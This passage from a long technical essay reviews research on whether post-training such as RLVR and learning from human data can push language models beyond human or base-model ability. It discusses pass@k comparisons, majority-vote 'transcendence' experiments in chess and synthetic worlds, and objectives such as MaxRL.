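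None of these levels by itself limits performance. A system confined to human concepts could still carry out a thousand-step argument that no human has the patience for. There is also no agreed way to count methods, since a mathematician may see the same idea in two proofs that look unrelated to a student.

### Eliciting a capability and creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes a distinction based on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can reach under finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in that set more reliable, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The algorithm alone does not determine which happens. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its base may only elicit capabilities, while plain imitation of solutions found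 by a search program may create them.

The proposal sorts target behaviours into four regimes:

- Covered behaviours, which the model already produces under ordinary sampling and the training data demonstrates well.
- Tail behaviours, which are rare but appear when one draws many samples.
- Behaviours behind a barrier, which require a series of unlikely intermediate steps.
- Unsupported behaviours, to which the base model gives no probability at all.

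Training in the first two regimes counts as elicitation, and training that gets past a barrier counts as creation. The fourth regime is empty for any model with an ordinary softmax, because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability. The proposal more or less acknowledges this when it calls strict support too weak a notion for judging capabilities.

Results from Wu and colleagues show that the conclusion can change with the number of attempts allowed per problem. They gave a set of dice problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after a long run of RLVR, and recorded the share of problems each version solved at least once.

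| Samples per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 8 | 2% | 92% |
| 32 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 32 samples, training appears to have created the ability to solve nine tenths of these problems. At 1,024 samples it appears to have created the ability to solve about half of them, and at 8,192 it appears only to have elicited abilities the base model already had, even though the two models are the same in every row. The proposal accepts this kind of dependence, describing accessible support as a diagnostic concept that can't be estimated in a unique way, and the regimes as relative to the base model, decoding rule, means of evaluation and compute budget.

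The barrier looks like a more promising place for a difference in kind, but the 20-step problem above fits both regimes. It needs a run of uncertain steps, which suggests a barrier, and a correct solution appears about once in a million samples, which puts it in the tail. Which regime applies depends on the search allowed. If a checker examines each step and the model can retry until it passes, the model needs an average of 40 single steps instead of a million complete attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a general result of this sort for simplified models. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, going beyond the base model's support can take a number of checks exponential in the answer's length, but with a check after every token the number grows only linearly.

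They also define the support without choosing a budget. An answer is on the support if its probability shrinks no faster than some power of its length, and off it if the model does little better than picking tokens at random. This definition works for families of increasingly long problems, but it cannot classify an individual problem. For a 100-token answer, a probability of one in a million can be written as 100^(−3), a power of the length, or as about 0.87^100, an exponential in the length. Many answers also fall between the two categories because they are far likelier than random tokens but far too rare to find.

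The line between eliciting and creating therefore depends on the sampling budget, but only weakly for long problems. If each extra step halves the chance of success, a budget a thousand times larger allows only about ten more steps. A problem with 200 such steps has a success rate of about 10^(−60), so no practical budget would solve it by sampling whole answers. If each step were 97% reliable, the model would solve the same problem about once in 440 attempts. Because improving the steps can shift the boundary much further than large increases in sampling, a claim that training "created" a long chain of reasoning should be checked against the base model's reliability on the individual steps.

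Researchers can also avoid a single cut-off and report a whole curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = P[ π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N ],

where the answers y come from the data distribution. This is the share of such answers to which the model gives at least N times too little probability. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about N answers and keeps the best. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse, so a better imitator overall can be a worse source of rare good answers. Computing the profile exactly requires the true probabilities of the data, which researchers have when the data comes from an artificial task or from another model. Nobody has them for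 human text.

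## Does human data already contain answers better than any one person's?

The third premise of the ceiling argument is that solutions derived from human data are at most human-level. If "human-level" refers to individuals, an old result about majority voting counts against this premise. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average about 61 of them will be right, give or take five, so the majority (at least 51) is right about 98% of the time. If each person instead has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

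When a question has more than two possible answers, a group vote can pick the right one even if most members are wrong. If 20 people in 100 give the right answer and the other 80 are spread roughly evenly over 40 wrong ones, each wrong answer gets about two votes and the right one wins.

None of the 101 people can answer with 98% accuracy, but anyone who has all their answers can, by choosing the most common one. Sharpening a model trained on those answers makes it choose the most common answer too, as in the earlier example of 100 people.

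### When the average beats its best contributor

Zhang and colleagues worked out when this happens. They imagine k experts, with each question going to one of them at random, and a model that learns from unlimited data. The model then reproduces the average of the experts' answer distributions f₁ to f_k:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ f_i(y | x).

A model "transcends" its experts if its average score on a test is higher than the best expert's. As noted earlier, the plain average cannot do this in the paper's setting. The paper's main theorem is that sampling from the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the model's most probable answer would beat that expert. This is because nearly all the probability moves to the top answer as the temperature falls toward zero, so the model's average score approaches that answer's score.

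The theorem does not establish when the most probable answer is a good one, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it is in two cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks at random 90% of the time. The right answer then makes up 19% of the data and each wrong answer 9%, so a model that always gives the most common answer is always right.

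The other case involves specialists who are perfect in their own field and guess elsewhere. With one chemist, one lawyer and ten possible answers per question, each specialist scores 55% on a test split evenly between the two fields. The averaged model also gives the right answer 55% of the time, but each wrong answer only 5% of the time, so sharpening raises its score to 100%.

Averaging has to come before sharpening. For example, two chess players might face the same position. One plays the right move 40% of the time and blunder A 60%, while the other plays the right move 40% of the time and blunder B 60%. A sharpened copy of either player always blunders. Their average plays the right move 40% of the time and each blunder 30%, so a sharpened copy of the average always plays the right move.

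These examples all depend on different people making different mistakes. If both players had favoured blunder A, the average would have favoured it as well.

### The chess experiment

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers (50 million parameters) on games people played on the chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model trained only on games by players below a rating cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the text of a game record one character at a time, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

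Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced strengths. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers varied the sampling temperature from 0.001, where the model almost always picks the most probable character, to 1.5, where its play is more random than the training data.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the first closer to 1450. Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. Even a 450-point gain over the 1000 cap is large, since under the usual rating formula a player with that advantage is expected to score about 93% against the weaker opponent. The model with the 1500 cap did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

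The researchers also examined individual moves, using positions from 100 games in which the 1000-cap model played against the weakest Stockfish setting. They used full-strength Stockfish to judge the moves the model would choose at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Plays the best move | Plays one of the best three | Plays one of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
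| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The gain in winning chances averaged only about two percentage points per position, but in some positions it was over five. This fits the idea of a vote. Weak players often choose reasonable moves and then blunder at an important moment. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move at that moment may still be a good one.

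Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 cap failed because a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one, whereas a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. To check, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Variety fell as the cap rose, as they had predicted. But the trend is based on only three datasets and mostly covers openings and endgames, because middle-game positions rarely repeat.

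Another possible explanation is that a small network that plays without seeing the board may be unable to get much past 1500, whatever games it learns from. The two successful models finished at about the same strength even though their caps were 300 points apart, as we would expect if the network itself were the limit. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

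The experiment is good evidence that a model learning from weak players can surpass the best of them. It does not show a model surpassing strong players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Voting, selecting and combining

Voting is only one way for a group to outperform its members. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three:

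- Skill denoising, in which people make different mistakes about the same questions and a majority vote cancels them.
- Skill selection, in which people know different subjects and each question goes to those who know about it.
- Skill generalisation, in which nobody knows the answer but several people each know a part of it.

To test these, they built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts. They then simulated experts who each believed some of these facts and some falsehoods, had the experts write short paragraphs, and trained language models on the paragraphs. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them beforehand.

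In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts.

Selection can make a model better than every individual expert without any sharpening. The proof that an average cannot beat its best member assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 10% of the time about chemistry, a chemist is the reverse, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. A model that copies this text exactly is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time in each field, while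 each specialist averages 50% across the two.

For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the unsharpened mixture can beat both only if

E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0,

where r_a(x) is expert a's average score on question x and g(a | x) is the share of the text about x that a wrote. In words, people must tend to write more where they are better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better at everything and also writes more, it holds, yet the mixture is still worse than a alone.

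In the selection experiment, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it did better the more the experts kept to their own subjects. The conditions were fairly generous, though, since even the least disciplined experts wrote about a fact from a topic they had mastered five times as often as one from a topic they knew nothing about. Abreu and colleagues also describe no step that gave the non-experts the same false beliefs, so some of the gain may have come from denoising.

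The generalisation task was harder and required combining facts from different experts. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model had to name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died, which neither expert could do. The researchers used a larger model, with a billion parameters, and included 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type.

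Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the result to 37%. Letting the model write the intermediate step first ("Galadron Abyss") raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step is one that some expert in the data knows.

They also offer a theory of why a model might learn to combine facts. A learner biased towards simple solutions can either memorise every two-step example or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Chaining is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity the rule adds. In the experiment there were 80,000 examples against at most 54,500 single facts, and the model still failed on most of the new combinations when it had to answer directly. Real training doesn't seem to follow this bias towards simplicity very closely.

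Sharpening alone can remove noise, because choosing the most common answer is the same as taking a majority vote. It contributes much less to learning which writers to follow on which subjects, or how to chain facts. The model learns these during its original training on text. Sharpening can make the results more consistent, and it may favour answers that write out the intermediate step if those are more probable. But its limit is still the model's own most probable answer.

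Thanks to selection and generalisation, a base model may therefore outperform every contributor before self-training begins.

### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

A more sweeping objection to premise 3 is that the training task, predicting text, may require more intelligence than the author needed to write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The author only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right reaches 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. For primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers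 to factor the product.

Many ordinary texts are also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to record how the experiment turned out, while a model has to predict it. Someone may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky adds that predicting a person's mistakes requires understanding that person, while making the mistakes does not. He concludes that the task of a GPT (a text-predicting model) is harder than "being an actual human".

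This is a real gap in premise 3. A human produced all the answers in the list, but had an easier way to produce them than the model does. If a model learned to predict such lists well, it could factor new products. It would have learned from human text to solve problems that the people who wrote it could not solve.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He agrees that predicting text does not imply a limit at human level, but thinks the comparison between the two tasks is confused. Human brains also predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. Both tasks are unlimited in principle, and both people and models work at them with limited resources, so Kulveit thinks it is more useful to ask how each system uses those resources. Predicting a particular person's random errors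 in detail would rarely be a good use of a model's resources.

Commenters disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reviewer accepted that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task, but accused the post of suggesting a stronger claim about how hard it is to be human. Another defended the post as making a point about incentives, that the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human ability. Kulveit accepted this version, and the objection to premise 3 requires nothing stronger.

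A trained model may still fall short of what its objective rewards. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move before each round, but in encrypted form. Perfect play is extraordinarily hard because it requires breaking the encryption. But a trained program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing beyond guessing, so the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence of its ability. Yudkowsky likewise does not expect GPT models to factor large products.

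Christiano asks the more practical question of how a model gets its useful abilities. It might develop its own powerful methods for predicting people, or it might copy the steps of human reasoning and reach good conclusions for the same reasons people do. He expects models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he also expects AI to transform the world long before then, when copying human reasoning may still matter a great deal. On this view, the objective doesn't limit how capable a model can become, but much of what a real model can do may still come from human methods.

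Two other commenters, titotal and Tom Shlomi, debated this using chess. Titotal argued that a model trained on every human game would learn to imitate human play, and Stockfish would easily beat it. Shlomi answered that if game records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when prompted with a statement that its side wins. Titotal replied that the model would still be matching patterns in human games. The models of Zhang and colleagues do not settle the dispute, because their game records put the result at the end.

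### Where pooling fails

Voting depends on independence, and people's mistakes are often far from independent. They read the same books, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple measure of the cost. If any two of n voters have correlation γ between being right, their vote share varies as much as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 people at the start of this section are worth about nine, whose majority would be right about 73% of the time instead of 98%. Adding people hardly helps, since no group with that correlation is worth more than ten independent voters.

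Some shared errors limit how accurate a group can be, whatever its size. *Odds Law* also proves that, as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability of meeting a question that people, on average, get right less than half the time. Suppose each person has a 65% chance of being right on nine questions in ten, and a 15% chance on the tenth because of a popular misconception. Each person then averages 60%. A very large group gets the nine ordinary questions right and the tenth wrong, so it scores 90%, well above its members' average, and adding more voters won't correct its answer to the tenth.

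*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which studies votes among language models, defines a "shared-error floor" as the chance that all of them agree on the same wrong answer. The votes alone can't reveal such an error, because they look the same as when every model is right. Strict sharpening can't detect this kind of error either.

Shared mistakes can be very common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares the answers of 15 models to multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These votes are among models rather than people, and a vote that counts weak and strong models equally can be less accurate than the best one even without shared errors. Still, the result shows that a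 majority can miss many questions that at least one member of the group answers correctly.

A vote also fails when only an expert minority is right. Suppose 10 specialists know the answer to a question, and most of 90 laypeople share the same misconception. If everyone writes about it once, the misconception is the most common answer. If each specialist writes 20 times while laypeople still write once, the specialists' 200 correct texts outnumber the laypeople's 90, and the right answer becomes the most common. Skill selection therefore works well on technical subjects that only specialists discuss, and is least reliable on popular myths, which laypeople repeat constantly.

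More context can make a specialist's answer more probable, for instance when a question uses the vocabulary of a professional journal. But someone still has to know which context goes with the truth. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) addresses this by training a program to judge when a group of models is reliable and when to trust a minority. The training uses a few thousand examples with known answers, which provide outside information that strict sharpening does not have.

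Finally, there are questions nobody has answered. A vote cannot produce a proof that no voter knows, and selection needs at least one person who knows it. Generalisation can answer some of these questions if different people already know the parts of the answer. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a system finds something that does not follow from combining existing knowledge in this way. Neither transcendence paper shows that training on human text can lead to such discoveries.

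### The ceiling that remains

If human level means the level of the typical contributor, premise 3 is false. Denoising alone can take a model well past that level, as it did in chess, and selection can do the same across subjects.

A model also isn't always limited to the level of the best individual in its data. The case for this is clearest across fields and weaker within one. The 1000-cap chess model beat every player in its data, but those players were beginners or modest amateurs, and the 1500-cap model failed to repeat the result. The best people in a field may make fewer random mistakes for a vote to remove, and they may be outvoted on the hardest questions. So a model that only sharpens what it learned from text might surpass every expert in range and reliability, but seldom answer a difficult question better than the leading specialist in that field could.

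The large group with time to work remains a plausible upper limit for denoising and selection. Both methods draw on what people had already written when the data was collected. A real group can use the same writing, and can also argue, run experiments and correct its shared mistakes. Generalisation might let a model combine known facts before any group does, but the group could combine them too if it looked.

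Even this ceiling is a limit on particular ways of using human data. The prediction objective does not impose it, as the list of prime products shows. None of the experiments here tested whether models trained on text alone have learned to do anything that a well-organised group could not.

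## Does training with verifiable rewards solve problems the base model cannot?

Even before self-training begins, pooling can make a base model better than the people it learned from. Premise 2 of the ceiling argument is that self-training then only moves probability among solutions the base model already has. This is true of strict sharpening almost by construction, but RLVR uses a verifier, so only experiments can show whether it is true of RLVR. Most of these experiments compare pass@k curves.

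### What a pass@k curve can show

Researchers test the base model and the trained model on the same problems many times and plot pass@k for both. The trained model's lead should vanish as k grows if training only sharpens the model, but should last if training adds solutions.

Drawing exactly k samples per problem would give a noisy estimate. The standard method draws a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and works out what share of all possible groups of k samples contains at least one correct answer:

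pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5. When k equals n there is only one group, and each problem counts as simply solved or unsolved. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each plot. The right-hand end of their curves, which carries the argument, is therefore the part that repeated sampling smooths least.

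On a single problem, the model with the higher chance of success per attempt also has the higher chance of success within any number of attempts, so the two models' pass@k curves can never cross. Curves for a whole benchmark cross only if training made some problems easier and others harder. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves 80 of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but the base model pulls ahead at 32 attempts per problem and eventually solves all 100.

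A genuine crossing therefore proves that training lost something, but not that it gained nothing. Much of the debate conflates these two claims. If the benchmark had ten more problems that only the trained model could solve, the curves in this example would still cross, at about 45 attempts.

Lucky guesses and the choice of sampling budget affect pass@k as well as empirical support. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so they base their argument on budgets of 128 to 1,024 samples. Benchmarks can also be very small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Wu and colleagues found that a base model solved 93.3% within 8,192 attempts and its trained version solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

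### The evidence for sharpening

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained on maths problems using RLVR. They also tested other maths models, two programming models and a model that answers questions about images. In maths, programming and visual reasoning, the base models overtook the trained ones as k grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two RLVR models known for strong AIME scores initially led their base models by nearly 30%, but they also lost their lead as k grew.

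To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

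Even so, it is hard to tell sound reasoning from luck. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct. One of them, to a question about a town of 900 residents, uses the right formula but gets two sums wrong, writing 1,924 for 2,024 and 805 for 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

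They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published subset of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that its base model did not, but failed on four that the base model solved.

A further test asked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. It used perplexity, which is

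exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | everything before it) )

for an answer of T tokens. The lower the number, the more predictable the model finds the text. The trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was already likely to produce them.

The perplexity test is the weakest part of their case. It covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide one decisive step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token answer a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The answer's perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would practically never write it.

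The size of the large-k deficit also varied more than the paper's summary suggests. In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six algorithms and tested the resulting models on 821 held-out competition problems. The table shows results for the base model, the standard GRPO algorithm at three points in training, and Reinforce++, one of the other five algorithms.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
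|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% |

After 150 steps, GRPO had more than doubled pass@1. At 256 attempts, it solved about six fewer problems than the base model, a drop of less than a percentage point, while Reinforce++ finished slightly ahead of the base model. The clear loss at 256 attempts came with further GRPO training, which by then was adding little to pass@1. On a looser reading, RLVR made the model far more reliable and left the range of problems it could solve about the same, until overtraining began to shrink that range. This still supports sharpening in the loose sense, but it gives less support to the claim that RLVR must narrow what a model can do.

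Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k. They take this to mean that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns and RLVR does not. But R1 was itself trained with RLVR. The comparison shows that outside solutions can help a small model solve problems it couldn't solve before, though not whether reinforcement learning had done the same for R1.

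### Counting gains and losses separately

One reply was that the training had been too short. In 2025 Liu, Diao and colleagues released ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). The paper's title claims that such training "expands reasoning boundaries". A theoretical paper, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), summarises the argument as the claim that long training keeps the trained model ahead.

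ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Wu and colleagues describe its recipe as GRPO with several additions to keep the model exploring. One addition periodically resets the reference point from which the KL penalty measures drift, so the model can move away from its starting point in stages. They also report ProRL's view that base models catch up only in fields where their earlier training was strong, such as mathematics, and that RLVR can add much more in other fields.

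Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models on about 3,400 problems, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. They compared each trained model with its base problem by problem, which separates gains from losses, whereas a pass@k curve shows only the net effect. "Gained" below means that only the trained model ever solved the problem, and "lost" means that only its base did.

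| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 36 | 163 | 2,400 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | 2,388 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. Chance could easily explain the 16 to 23 split in the last row, but not plausibly the 48 to 175 split.

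The counts are evidence against both sides. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 problems that its base model had failed thousands of times, and 39 of them were outside mathematics, as we would expect if ProRL is right. But it could no longer solve more than three times as many problems that the base model had solved, including 113 outside mathematics.

The effect of the same training varied by task. On hard graph-colouring problems, where neighbouring points must get different colours, ProRL answered 96% correctly on the first attempt and its base model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%, so the training made the model much more reliable but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve with that many attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, one of them a different version of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a task that involves counting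 animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%.

### Are the crossings real?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the published crossings were more than noise. Estimates of pass@100 and pass@101 use nearly the same samples, so if one curve dips below another by chance, it tends to stay there over many values of k. Separate error bars at each k don't account for this. Yang resampled whole problems to compute a single error band for the difference between the two curves across all k, and accepted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

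Nine public RLVR models went through this test, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models behind Yue and colleagues' main maths results. One narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for testing several models at once. The data were too limited to establish the crossings, which may still be real.

Yang also found that the limit on answer length can decide the result. An answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong, and base models ramble more. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, hit the limit in 12% of attempts and its base model in 31%, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but within the margin of error. At 32,000, with the same models and the same 1,000 problems, the crossing was statistically supported.

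The cleanest comparison used 1,060 new competition problems and the 32,000-token limit. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts. The evidence did not show that the two 7-billion-parameter models fell behind theirs. In further runs from another small base model, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. The effect that Yue and colleagues described therefore does occur, at least in small models, but it is less universal than their curves suggested.

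### Why training loses problems

Problems that the base model solves equally often can have very different solve rates after RLVR, so RLVR is not a uniform kind of sharpening. Yang gives the example of two AIME 2024 problems that ProRL's base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

Training made hard problems easier on average. Among problems that a base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those that training helped typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved. The trained models' whole deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model had solved but whose solve rate fell to zero after training. On these problems, more than 99% of the trained models' attempts ended normally with a final answer, so running out of room or garbling the format doesn't explain the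 failures. The answer was usually the same wrong one, and often the base model's most common mistake. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, the trained models failed on most of these problems.

This looks much like the multiplication example from the beginning, where strict sharpening settled on 398 because it was the most common answer, except that RLVR has a verifier that would have rejected the mistake. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation using an idealised model with one right and one wrong way to answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 85% of batches of 16 contain no correct answer for the verifier to reward, so training can settle on the wrong approach before the right one appears in a batch. The idealised model predicts that losses will be concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves, because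 correct answers keep appearing for problems it often solves, and problems it never solves can't be lost.

Losses of this kind can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RLVR, a "non-trivial fraction" became solvable, among held-out problems as well as training problems, but the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gain. Some of the apparent gain must be luck, but luck does not explain why total pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems.

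### Changing what training rewards

That result suggests that the choice of which problems to emphasise matters a great deal. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an objective. Let s be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of s, which is pass@1. The proposed method, MaxRL, aims at the average of log s instead. The logarithm has a useful expansion:

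log s = −[ (1 − s) + (1 − s)²/2 + (1 − s)³/3 + … ].

The term (1 − s)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so raising log s means raising pass@k for every k, with weight 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, while MaxRL keeps about as many terms as there are samples per problem. This takes only a small code change, which is to divide by the number of correct samples instead of the total number of samples.

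The effect is to shift attention toward hard problems. The table gives the weight that each method puts on a small improvement in s.

| Chance of success per attempt | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL with 16 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves. The paper conjectures that this may contribute to the losses at large k when the training set has many easy problems.

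In the largest experiment, the researchers trained two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems and tested them on four benchmarks, including AIME 2025. GRPO did poorly at large k, as in earlier work. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the first attempt and improved on the base model's pass@k in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed 2 to 19 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

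Both methods had the same base models, problems and verifier, so learning from verified answers does not inevitably cause the deficit at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* claims in its full title that "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price". This may be compatible with MaxRL's results, since the paper counts gains and losses problem by problem, and losses on some problems can coexist with a net gain. But MaxRL's success does not prove that training lets a model solve problems the base model could not, because an objective that makes rare solutions more common will raise pass@k at any sampling budget where the base model was still missing them.

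### Agents that search

On mathematics problems of this kind, the model writes one long answer and receives one verdict. Yue and colleagues suspected that this was part of the limitation, and suggested that models might do better if they acted over many turns and got information back from their surroundings. *KARL* (2026), from the company Databricks, tests something close to that with agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents, reading the results, and searching again, sometimes for 100 steps or more. When the record of a search grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues.

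The researchers started from an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and trained it in rounds. For one agent, which writes biomedical reports, the best score among k attempts (max@k) rose at every k in every round. After three rounds, one attempt from the trained model was as good as the best of eight from the base model, and its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen.

The researchers also tracked training questions for a second agent, which looks for a single person or thing that fits many clues. Of the questions the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent solved 37% at least once. They had left these questions out of training, so the agent could not have memorised their answers. The trained agent also solved, at least once, every question the base model had always solved.

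*KARL* takes these results as evidence that reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening. The main difficulty is that sixteen attempts is below the point where many of the maths curves crossed, so a sharpened model should be ahead there. Sixteen failures are also weak evidence that the base model cannot solve a question. If it had a 3% chance on each of the failed questions, another sixteen attempts would solve about 39% of them, slightly more than the 37% the trained agent solved. A second run of the base model would show how much of that 37% is due to training. The biomedical reports receive a graded score, so max@16 can rise there because the reports improve, even if no question becomes newly solvable.

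In a smaller experiment in the same paper, one model searched and another wrote the summaries. Accuracy was 44% with the untrained model in both roles and 54% when the trained model took over only the summaries. Training had improved one component skill, deciding what to keep, and that skill helped even when another model did the searching. As in the earlier 20-step problem, modest improvements like this can add up to a large difference over a task of 100 steps.

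### What separates the results

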